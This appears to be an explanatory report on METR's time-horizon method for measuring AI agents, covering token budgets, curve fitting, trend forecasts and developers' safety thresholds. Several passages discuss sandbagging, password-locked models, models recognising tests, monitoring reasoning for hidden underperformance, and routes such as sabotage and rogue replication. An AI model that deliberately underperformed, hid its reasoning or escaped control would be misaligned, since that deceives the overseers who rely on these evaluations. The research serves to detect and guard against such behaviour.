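Early evidence suggested that a generous token limit would not hold scores down. Kwa and colleagues found that all the models they tested did better with more tokens, but most stopped improving far below the limit. In the February 2026 comparison, METR raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million tokens to 32 million, and its preliminary time horizon barely changed.

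In cybersecurity, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported in March 2026 that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allowed. AISI and the security company Irregular had run models on their private hacking challenges with unusually large budgets, up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

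An attempt at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Evaluators have to pay for several attempts at every task in a suite, but an attacker with one target may need only a few. To judge whether the extra tokens are worth the cost, Irregular divides the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If ten attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, each success costs $50. The cost per success tends to fall at first as the budget grows, because more attempts succeed, and then rises as agents spend their tokens on approaches that have already failed.

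Small budgets do the most damage to measurements of long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared how long tasks take people with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to complete them, using AISI's hacking challenges and METR's software tasks. The relationship is roughly a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs between 5 and 10 times as many tokens (10^0.7 ≈ 5). Tasks vary a lot around this trend, but the trend means that a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones that determine a strong model's horizon. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

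For the best current models, AISI estimated that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the 80% time horizon on hacking challenges from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. (The 80% horizon is the task length at which a model would succeed four times out of five.) The higher figure is rough, since the longest challenge in the suite takes a person 12 hours. The trend in time horizons over the past year's models was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

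These gains don't appear everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They compared the scores at the largest budgets that evaluators typically use with the scores at still larger ones:

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
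|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | Work at the command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Evaluators were already giving agents millions of tokens for software tasks, and the table shows only the gains from adding more. The small gains therefore don't mean that agents can program with few tokens. The FrontierMath result is imprecise because the researchers used only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models.

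Part of the improvement also came from letting the models keep submitting answers. In half of the attempts, the researchers told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Someone who doesn't know the answer can't give this feedback, but a hacker's agent can often check for itself whether an attack has worked, which may be one reason large budgets help so much in cybersecurity.

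This also helps reconcile AISI's findings with METR's. Most of METR's software tasks take a person a few hours or less, so 8 million tokens may be enough for them. On MirrorCode, a benchmark of software projects that can take people weeks, one recent model used up to a billion tokens and made progress that earlier models couldn't.

### Too much tuning, too little, and unequal amounts

A score can also make a model look better than it is. Evaluators might fit the scaffold to the test tasks, or classify real failures as spurious. If an agent passes 40 of 100 attempts and the evaluators count 20 of its failures as passes, its success rate rises from 40% to 60%. The model may also have seen the solutions in training, or a bug in the scoring program may pass a wrong answer.

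Too little tuning is more dangerous than too much in a safety evaluation, and a developer who wants to release a model has a reason to under-tune it. METR therefore proposed asymmetric rules. Evaluators may rerun or excuse failures at their discretion, but outsiders should suspect gaming if the exclusions lower the total score. Evaluators need specific evidence, such as long passages copied from a known solution, before they discount a high score as memorised. A third party can read the records of failed attempts to check that each has an explanation and that no easily fixed problem remained.

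Comparisons between models can be wrong even if every individual score is a fair lower bound. For the original time-horizon paper, Kwa and colleagues put most of their elicitation work into o1 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ran the other models with the same scaffolds and at most minor changes. They describe their results as a reasonable lower bound and accept that some models may be more capable than they measured. If an engineer spends three weeks on elicitation for one model and an afternoon on another, some of the difference between their scores comes from the unequal effort. The same problem can distort a trend over several years, because evaluators get better at building scaffolds.

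Using the same set-up for every model removes differences in elicitation effort, but it may favour models whose training happens to suit that set-up. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models across the same wide range of token budgets and publishing the whole curve, so that readers can see whether a model was still improving at the largest budget.

AISI uses different token limits for different purposes. To track the trend in hacking ability, it keeps its old limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, although it acknowledges that this understates what models can do. The low limit keeps new results comparable with old ones. With a higher limit, the best models would also complete so many of the tasks that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. In its simulated network attacks, AISI wants to know how far an agent can get, so it allows up to 100 million tokens, and it expects that agents would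 get further with more.

### Allowing for what the evaluators missed

Evaluators can't prove that nobody else will get better performance from a model. METR asks them only to declare that they know of no easy way to improve it dramatically. It doesn't expect them to rule out that another team might try a hundred ideas and find one that works within a week. Evaluators cover that possibility with a safety margin.

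In the example protocol that METR (2024) published with its guidelines, evaluators measure the model, raise its score by a margin to account for further elicitation and any planned training, and compare the higher score with the developer's thresholds. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards at a time horizon of 16 hours. Its evaluators think another team could double the horizon with a better set-up, and the developer expects its own training to double it again before the next test. The safeguards then have to be ready when the measured horizon reaches 4 hours, since 4 × 2 × 2 = 16. Evaluators also have to allow for chance in the results. If a developer wants to be 95% confident that its model is below a threshold, METR recommends repeating the tasks until the whole confidence interval lies below the threshold, or treating the model as if it had crossed it.

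In 2024, METR offered one very cautious threshold. If a model scored under one hour on an early version of the horizon measure, METR thought it unlikely that keeping, using or releasing the model, or training a successor with four times the effective compute, would carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. Leading models passed one hour in 2025, so developers can no longer rely on that assurance.

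How large the margin should be depends on who might get hold of the model and what they could spend. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy of extrapolating from its own elicitation effort to the resources of the attackers it worries about. The reviewers gave the policy 75% on this point and wanted more detail about what those resources were. In AISI's cybersecurity results, the larger token budget alone lengthened the horizon about sevenfold, so a company that had tested at the small budget and allowed for a doubling would have greatly underestimated the model's abilities.

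Fine-tuning the model on the kind of task being tested can narrow the uncertainty, because someone who stole the model could do the same. But it doesn't give a firm upper limit on what the model can do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes some mundane ways this can fail. Evaluators may have too few examples to train the model on, or the model may be capable of better, inhuman strategies that it would never learn by imitating people.

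Evaluators can at least test their own methods. METR suggests trying the whole procedure on a password-locked model, which a developer has trained to perform below its ability until someone enters a password. If the evaluators can't recover the full score without the password, they might also miss sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance. METR also recommends checking the margin afterwards, by having a second team try to beat the first team's score and by comparing the projected abilities with those of later agents.

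## The 50% time horizon and how it is calculated (March 2025)

For each task, METR measures how long a skilled person takes and how often a model succeeds. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues published a method for turning these measurements into a single time horizon, and METR still uses that method with only small changes.

METR first sorts the model's attempts into passes and failures. Most tasks have only those two outcomes, but some are scored on a scale. For those, METR usually sets the pass mark at the target it gave the human baseliners, and an attempt that just misses it counts as a failure. For the 2025 paper, METR ran about eight attempts per model at each task, so a model's success rate on a task might be five out of eight.

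Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR reported in its post announcing the paper that the models of early 2025 completed almost every task that took a person less than four minutes, but fewer than one in ten of those that took more than about four hours. Across the suite, the logarithm of the time a person took accounted for about 83% of the variation in the models' average success rate. The relationship is weaker for any single model, because averaging over models smooths out their individual strengths and weaknesses.

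### Fitting a curve to each model

METR summarises each model's results with a curve that starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here P is the predicted chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and P is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. The logarithms count doublings, so moving from one-minute to two-minute tasks affects the odds of success as much as moving from one-hour to two-hour tasks.

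Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. The first figure gives h, and the second gives β. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so β(log₂ 120 − log₂ 24) has to equal the natural logarithm of 4:

β × log₂ 5 = ln 4
β × 2.32 = 1.39
β ≈ 0.6

The curve then predicts the model's success at any other length. A 15-minute task is three halvings below the horizon, and an 8-hour task is two doublings above it:

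15 minutes: P = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6 × 3)) ≈ 86%
8 hours: P = 1 / (1 + exp(0.6 × 2)) ≈ 23%

Each doubling of the task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8 at any point on the curve, so the curve is symmetrical. This model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, so its 20% horizon must be five times its 50% horizon, or ten hours. METR assumes this symmetry by choosing the formula.

To find h and β for a real model, METR searches for the pair of values that would make the observed passes and failures most probable. Each task contributes this amount to the total that METR maximises:

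w × (S ln P + (1 − S) ln(1 − P))

S is the share of attempts that the model passed, P is the curve's prediction for the task, and w is a weight. The logarithms heavily penalise a confident prediction that turns out wrong. A failure on a task where the curve predicted 50% success contributes ln 0.5, or about −0.7. A failure where it predicted 99.9% success contributes ln 0.001, or about −6.9. If a strong model fails a few very easy tasks, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter to give those failures a higher probability. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that this pushes the estimated 80% horizon down and the 50% horizon up. Until March 2026, METR's code also penalised steep curves by mistake, which flattened them a little more.

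The method comes from item response theory, a set of statistical techniques for analysing exams. An exam analyst normally estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the candidates together, from the candidates' answers. Kwa and colleagues fixed each task's difficulty in advance, using the human time, and estimated only the model's side of the formula. Their result is therefore in minutes instead of on an abstract scale, but the method can't correct the difficulty of a task that is slow for people but easy for models. The formula also doesn't account for lucky guesses, although a random answer to some multiple-choice SWAA questions has a one in four chance of being right. Kwa and colleagues found that this affected only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

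### Weights and error bars

Many of METR's tasks belong to families of similar tasks. In one family, for example, the agent has to make crossword puzzles of different sizes, and an agent that can make one of them can probably make others. If every task counted equally, a large family could dominate the result. METR therefore gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n. In a family of 16, each task has a weight of 1/4, so the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

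The horizon also depends on which tasks METR happened to choose. Kwa and colleagues estimated how much it would vary across equally reasonable sets of tasks by using a hierarchical bootstrap, which builds new samples from the existing one. A program draws task families at random, returning each to the pool, until it has as many as the real suite. Some families turn up two or three times and others not at all. The program draws tasks from each chosen family in the same way, then attempts from each chosen task. It fits the curve to the resulting data and records the horizon. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the confidence interval.

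The program draws whole families of tasks first because an AI system that succeeds or fails at one task tends to do the same at similar ones. If the program drew all the tasks independently, it would treat 16 crosswords as 16 separate pieces of evidence, and the interval would be too narrow.

METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), written by one of the paper's main authors, says that the intervals have usually run from about half the estimate to about double it, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The intervals are wide partly because few tasks have lengths near any given horizon. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long in the original suite. The intervals also don't account for errors in the human times, which the bootstrap treats as exact.

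METR can compare models somewhat more precisely than it can measure any one of them. Tasks that take humans the same time vary a lot in how hard they are for AI systems, and a task that is unexpectedly hard for one model tends to be hard for the others too. If METR happened to choose tasks that are easy for AI systems, all the horizons would be too long. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in the rate of improvement from model to model than in any one model's horizon.

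### Ord's half-life

METR's formula describes how success falls with task length without giving a reason for it. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed a simpler formula with a reason built in. Ord assumed that an agent has the same chance of going wrong in every minute of human work that a task contains, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. The chance of success is then:

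P = 0.5^(t/h)

The 50% horizon becomes a half-life, so an agent with a two-hour half-life has a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task, 25% for a four-hour task and about 6% for an eight-hour task. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success.

Ord's assumption would hold if a long task were a chain of small steps and failing any one of them ruined the whole task. This implies that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues found that agents were getting better at this. In 12 of 31 failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4, the agent kept repeating an action that didn't work. OpenAI's later o1 did this in only two of 32 failures, though the tasks it failed were harder than the ones GPT-4 had failed. Half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting too early.

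Ord's formula has no separate parameter for steepness, so the 50% horizon determines all the others. The 80% horizon is 0.322 times as long as the 50% horizon, or 39 minutes for a model with a two-hour 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh as long, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon will reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does.

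Ord drew this curve over the published results for six agents. It fitted some agents better than METR's curve and others worse, and Ord judged the two about equally good overall. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was about a quarter of the 50% horizon instead of the third that a constant failure rate predicts, but Ord thought the difference was within the margin of error. Ord preferred the constant failure rate because it was simpler, with one number to estimate per agent instead of two, but had not yet tested it formally against METR's curve.

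That test came in January 2026, when Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. Engineers and medical researchers use Weibull curves when the risk of failure changes over time. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, the formula is:

P = 0.5^((t/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, this is Ord's formula. If κ is below 1, the risk per minute falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the early part becomes more likely to get through each later part. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted that the failure rate was probably not constant.

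These are the predictions of the three curves for a model with a two-hour horizon:

| | METR's curve (β = 0.6) | Constant failure rate | Weibull curve (κ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 15-minute task | 86% | 92% | 82% |
| Success on a 2-hour task | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success on an 8-hour task | 23% | 6% | 20% |
| Success on a 16-hour task | 14% | 0.4% | 9% |
| 80% horizon | 24 minutes | 39 minutes | 18 minutes |
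| 99% horizon | 35 seconds | 104 seconds | 6 seconds |

Ord's original curve underestimates success rates on long tasks and overestimates them on short ones. METR's curve and the Weibull curve fit about equally well. Hamilton found that METR's fitted better for seven models and the Weibull for seven others, and that METR's fitted slightly better in a combined analysis.

METR's data show whether each attempt passed, not where it went wrong, so a κ below 1 is not enough to conclude that agents become more reliable as they work. Ord had already described another possible explanation, in which the failure rate is constant within each task but higher in some tasks than in others. In that case, agents will fail most tasks with high rates even when the tasks are short, and most of their successes on long tasks will be on those with low rates. The average success rate across the suite will then fall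 more slowly with task length than it would if every task had the same constant failure rate, even though no agent became more reliable partway through a task.

The same problem affects the comparison with people. Hamilton estimated a κ of about 0.37 for METR's baseliners. At that value, people with a two-hour horizon would have a 31% chance of completing an eight-hour task, but only a 73% chance of completing a 15-minute one. Ord suggested that people might be better than current AI systems at correcting their earlier mistakes, which would point to an important weakness in those systems. But the human figures combine people of different abilities, which lowers κ just as combining easy and hard tasks does. Many of the baseliners also gave up early because of how METR paid them.

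### What 50% means

An agent with a two-hour horizon could pass every two-hour task on half of its attempts, or pass half of the tasks every time and always fail the rest. METR found something in between for GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

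This matters a lot to anyone who can check an agent's work and ask it to try again. If every attempt were like a coin toss, four attempts would produce at least one success 94% of the time. Now suppose that a third of the tasks always succeed, a third always fail and a third succeed half the time. One attempt still has a 50% chance of success, but four attempts raise it only to about 65%, and more attempts can never raise it above 67%. The user would do better to learn which tasks the agent can do than to keep asking it to retry.

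METR uses 50% mainly because it is the easiest level to estimate. Passes and failures are about equally common at that level, so each attempt provides a lot of information about where the curve lies, and the result depends little on which formula METR chooses. But a 50% chance of success is too low for much practical work. A company can't hand over all its two-hour jobs to an agent with a two-hour horizon, and some jobs are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time.

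METR therefore also publishes an 80% horizon, which it reads off the same fitted curve. The curve has only two parameters, so a change at one end affects the other. If a new model does better than its predecessor on very long tasks and the same on short ones, the curve becomes flatter, and the new model's 80% horizon can be lower than its predecessor's. METR's *Time horizon limitations* recommends a more flexible curve for anyone with enough tasks to fit one. METR's own suite could support only a few more parameters, and the original analysis already needed about 300,000 curve fits, mostly for the error bars.

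METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because the estimate depends heavily on the choice of curve. In the table above, three curves that agree at 50% give 99% horizons ranging from six seconds to nearly two minutes. Ord reported that in the fits to real models, the Weibull curve's 99% horizon was a twentieth as long as the one from METR's curve. Only a lot of data on very easy tasks could settle which is right. METR estimates that it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, whereas the whole 2025 suite had 170. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time.

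The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If errors in the instructions or scoring made 2% of them impossible, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and METR would have to conclude that every model's 99% horizon was zero. METR expects 99% horizons to grow at about the same rate as the others because the 50% and 80% trends are so similar. That evidence is weaker than it looks, since both horizons come from the same curve. If the curve's steepness stays roughly the same from model to model, the 80% horizon will be about the same fraction of the 50% horizon each time, and the two will double at about the same rate.

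### What counts as one long task

An agent that can do a day's work often can't do two days' work by repeating the process. Under Ord's half-life model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing each day's work has only a 25% chance of completing both days' work. If the second day's work builds on the first, success on one day can't make up for failure on the other.

METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a long task. An agent with a one-hour horizon will solve about 500 of them, which is no evidence that it could do anything longer than an hour. If METR required correct answers to all 1,000, it would mostly be measuring how rarely the agent makes mistakes. An agent that solved each problem 99% of the time would have less than one chance in 20,000 of solving them all.

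METR wouldn't call searching ten million words for one sentence a long task either. It would take one person weeks, but many readers or copies of a model could each search a small part.

METR also wants each task to be self-contained, which is harder to require of very long projects because people rarely work for months without talking to anyone. None of the tasks in METR's original suite involved an exchange with a colleague or manager. If METR one day estimated a horizon of three years, it would be unclear whether the model could replace someone who gets regular feedback on a three-year project, or only someone who works entirely alone.

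### The first results

Kwa and colleagues applied the method to models from GPT-2, released in 2019, to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. GPT-2 could not take in enough text to work in METR's scaffold, so the researchers scored it zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task. This was reasonable, since the far more capable GPT-3 also scored zero on them. OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3, so the researchers tested the closest available version and used the original's release date.

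GPT-2's horizon was at most a few seconds. The later models had these 50% horizons:

| Model | 50% horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | 29 |
| o1 | 39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 |

The paper's abstract gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon as around 50 minutes, which is well within the margin of error. Its 80% horizon was about 15 minutes. Across the models, 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. The best models could do some tasks that took an expert hours, but were reliable only on tasks of a few minutes, which helped explain why models that beat experts in exams were still of limited use at work.

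To measure the trend, the researchers plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line by ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared vertical distances between the points and the line:

log h = a + b × release date

A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope, b, gives the doubling time. The 50% horizon had doubled every 212 days (about seven months), with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. At that rate, the horizon becomes about 3.3 times as long each year. The 80% horizon had doubled every 213 days.

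### Checks on the trend

Before arriving at the seven-month figure, Kwa and colleagues measured nine models from 2023 and 2024 using only HCAST and RE-Bench. They found a doubling time of about six months, with very wide error bars, and about three months when they kept only the 2024 models. They then added the SWAA questions, which let them include older models and check whether the trend went back further.

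With Claude 3.7 Sonnet added, the horizons of models released since 2023 doubled every 191 days on the longer tasks alone, and extending that trend backwards roughly predicted the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3. This comparison tests only the rate of growth, because the old models' horizons were measured on very different tasks from the new ones'. The growth rate over six years is much the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

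The researchers repeated the calculation on SWE-bench Verified, the collection of real bug reports, and again found exponential growth. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 104 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They attributed the difference to the benchmark's time estimates, which were much too low for its easiest problems. Weak models can solve only the easy problems, so their horizons came out too short, which made progress look faster than it was. Claude 3 Opus, for example, had a horizon of less than a minute on SWE-bench Verified and more than six minutes on METR's tasks, while o1's was slightly longer on SWE-bench Verified.

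Giving partial credit instead of scoring each task as a pass or failure made a bigger difference to the horizons themselves, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's to nearly two hours. Kwa and colleagues thought this overstated the model's ability, since getting half marks on most tasks is easier than matching a person on half of them. The results were largely robust to other checks, including using only the fastest or slowest baseliner for each task, changing the weights, and removing RE-Bench. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones, but improved at a similar rate on both.

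The researchers also compared different shapes for the trend. An exponential curve explained at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. A straight line on an ordinary scale fitted poorly, as did a hyperbola, which rises to infinity on a particular date. The comparison couldn't rule out an S-shaped curve that eventually levels off, or a curve whose growth rate increases slowly, because both look just like an exponential in their early part. The researchers thought that, with data from 11 models, a formula with more parameters would probably fit the noise. In a later Bayesian re-analysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, four shapes fitted equally well but gave different forecasts.

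There is also a theoretical reason to expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially at some point. If an AI system had at least a 50% success rate on every task human experts can do, its horizon would be infinite, because its success rate would not fall below 50% at any task length. Exponential growth can't produce an infinite horizon in a finite time.

Kwa and colleagues nevertheless extended the exponential trend to a horizon of one month, which they counted as 167 working hours. Reaching that horizon from o1's 39 minutes takes about eight doublings, or nearly five years. They chose a month partly because new employees often start to be useful to a company after about that long, so an AI system with such a horizon might be able to learn a job as a person does.

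The forecast date depends much more on the doubling time than on the starting point. If o1's true horizon were half as long as measured, the one-month horizon would arrive one doubling later, or about seven months. If all the measured horizons were ten times too long, the delay would be about two years. If the doubling time were twice as long, the delay would be nearly five years.

After allowing for chance in the tasks, attempts, models and human times, the researchers gave an 80% interval of late 2028 to early 2031 for the arrival of the one-month horizon. They assumed that the trend since 2019 would continue, and said that their real uncertainty was larger. They calculated an even chance that the horizon would arrive in 2027 or early 2028 if the faster trend of 2024 and early 2025 continued instead. In the nine months after the paper, horizons became about six times as long, compared with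 the increase to about two and a half times implied by the seven-month trend.

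## Using the measurement to judge a release (2023–2025)

Before a company can use a measurement such as a four-hour time horizon to judge whether a model is safe to release, someone has to decide how much ability would be dangerous and what the company must do when a model reaches that level. In September 2023, before it had developed the time-horizon measure, METR (then called ARC Evals) proposed that AI developers adopt responsible scaling policies. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes these as policies in which a developer states what level of ability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would stop releasing or improving models until its protections were adequate.

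A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. One of METR's examples was a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new problems. A developer whose model could do this would need very good security to prevent people from stealing the weights and the model from sending them out itself. Without that security, the developer might have to confine the model to extremely secure settings or pause development.

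METR hoped the idea would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. Both could agree to stop if tests found dangerous abilities and to continue otherwise. That agreement depends on reliable tests, and METR said there was no guarantee that anyone could build tests that caught early warning signs without constant false alarms. It also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation. METR suggested an exception that would let a developer continue past its own limits if competitors were creating unacceptable risks and nothing else had worked, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

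### A threshold in expert hours

Anthropic (2023) had adopted the first of these policies a week earlier and thanked ARC Evals for its advice, particularly on testing autonomy. Its autonomy threshold already used human working time, as Anthropic planned to test models on tasks that an expert could complete in roughly two to eight hours. In one of the five placeholder tasks, the model had to set up a working imitation of Anthropic's online service to steal customers' access keys. Anthropic allowed about $1,000 per attempt, roughly the cost of an expert for eight hours.

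A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it crossed the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. Anthropic set this bar low on purpose. A model that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts has about an even chance of at least one success in ten:

1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 52%

If the success curve has a steepness of β = 0.6, a model that completes 7% of four-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of about 12 minutes. The actual horizon would be longer because a model tends to fail the same tasks every time. Even so, a model would have triggered the alarm long before its horizon reached four hours.

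Anthropic also wanted to avoid training a model past the danger level between two tests. It measured training in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. It promised to test its models whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements made after training. It aimed to design the tests so that models would reach the threshold at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected them to reach the danger level. If a model narrowly missed the threshold, its effective compute could then grow fourfold before the next test and the model would still be short of the danger level. If a model crossed the threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training.

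### The thresholds of 2025

Two years later, the largest developers had moved their attention from models that copy themselves to models that automate AI research. These were the thresholds for AI research in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the last as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025):

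| Company | First threshold | Second threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (May 2025) | The model can do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely | The model can dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | The model can fully automate AI research, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
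| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | People have used the model to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past | The model can replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost |

The companies attached different consequences to these levels. At its first threshold, Anthropic required security strong enough to stop most non-state attackers and a written case that it had dealt with the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. OpenAI required only stronger security at its first threshold. At its second, it promised to halt further development until it had determined what safeguards would be enough.

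OpenAI had treated autonomy as a single category. In 2025 it made self-improvement a category with binding thresholds and moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to a list of subjects for further research, because it thought the accounts of how they would cause harm were not yet mature. Anthropic no longer had a separate threshold for self-replication either.

None of the three companies stated a threshold as a time horizon. Anthropic came closest, with an early checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. Anthropic aimed to have its stronger security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached this checkpoint, and would then start testing for the full research thresholds. Microsoft's policy, which METR also quotes, referred to tasks equivalent to several days of human work.

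Anthropic's checkpoint resembles a time horizon, but Anthropic didn't say how often the model had to succeed. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours. It would reach the checkpoint if that required a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks, but not if it required the same rate on eight-hour tasks.

The research thresholds are even harder to connect with a measurement. A company can confirm that a model has reached Google DeepMind's first threshold only after AI progress has sped up, which is too late for an early warning. And nobody can tell from a horizon alone whether a model does the work of an entry-level researcher. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes other tests that the company used. In one, models had to reproduce code changes that OpenAI's employees had made. In another, they had to diagnose 20 real research problems, each of which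 had delayed a major project by at least a day. GPT-5's reasoning version scored 2% on the second test, higher than any earlier OpenAI model, and OpenAI judged it to be below the first self-improvement threshold.

### The inability argument

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models' own limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. This is an inability argument: a model is safe in some respect because it isn't capable of doing the harm. A complete version has five steps:

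1. Describe a route by which the model could cause serious harm.
2. Estimate the least ability that the model would need for that route.
3. Measure the model's ability, and check that its failures reflect its own limits and not the test set-up.
4. Add a margin for ability that the evaluators failed to bring out, and for progress before the next test.
5. Compare the result with the ability needed.

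If the ability needed is clearly higher than the ability measured, the company can rely on its existing safeguards for the time being. Anthropic's 2025 policy required its staff to make this kind of argument before keeping a model under ordinary safeguards. They had to test a version without the safety training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and forecast how much the results might improve before the next full round of tests.

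The argument covers only routes to harm that someone has thought of, so Anthropic's staff also had to argue that they hadn't overlooked any substantial one. If they couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed it. Anthropic acknowledged that it might apply stronger safeguards for a long period to models that hadn't been shown to be close to a threshold, because it couldn't rule out the risk.

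### METR's assessment of GPT-5

Before OpenAI released GPT-5's reasoning version on 7 August 2025, METR spent three weeks on an inability argument, which is a case that a model lacks the abilities needed to cause particular harms. It covered three routes to harm: the model could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, mislead researchers about its abilities and sabotage AI development, or escape and operate independently, which METR calls rogue replication.

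METR measured a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours for GPT-5, with a confidence interval from 65 minutes to four and a half hours. OpenAI's previous reasoning model, o3, had a horizon of about an hour and a half. METR judged that GPT-5 was in line with the trend and far from capable enough for any of the three routes. OpenAI's summary of the assessment gives no horizon at which METR would have reached a different conclusion. In its next assessment, in November, METR treated a horizon of 20 hours as still below the danger level.

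For the margin, METR said that its conclusions would probably still hold after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5. Another step that large would bring the horizon to about three hours and 20 minutes. METR later saw a flaw in this definition. It amounts to saying that the next model will be safe if it isn't much more capable, but the margin is meant to allow for not knowing how capable the next model will be. METR decided to define future margins by inputs such as calendar time or computing power.

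A low horizon is weak evidence of limited ability if the model was underperforming on purpose. METR therefore had another AI model read GPT-5's reasoning in 789 attempts, and found no clear evidence of deliberate underperformance. METR's staff also read some of the reasoning and found that GPT-5 sometimes recognised it was being tested. In one attempt, it correctly named both METR and the task.

Reading the reasoning helps only if training hasn't taught the model to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. METR couldn't establish this from outside, so it sent OpenAI a list of assumptions to confirm. OpenAI stated that:

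- it had not artificially suppressed any relevant ability in the model
- it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning
- the abilities METR measured fitted the trend that OpenAI expected from the amount of training
- it knew of no techniques or internal tools that would drastically improve the model's performance.

METR called the assessment a big step forward, partly because OpenAI's answers had made it more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. But it pointed out that if it had found a serious danger, the best time to introduce safeguards would already have passed, because even before a model's release, someone can steal it or it can do harm inside the company. METR concluded that developers should make such assessments before or during training, or leave enough margin to cover later models.

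### Forecasting six months ahead

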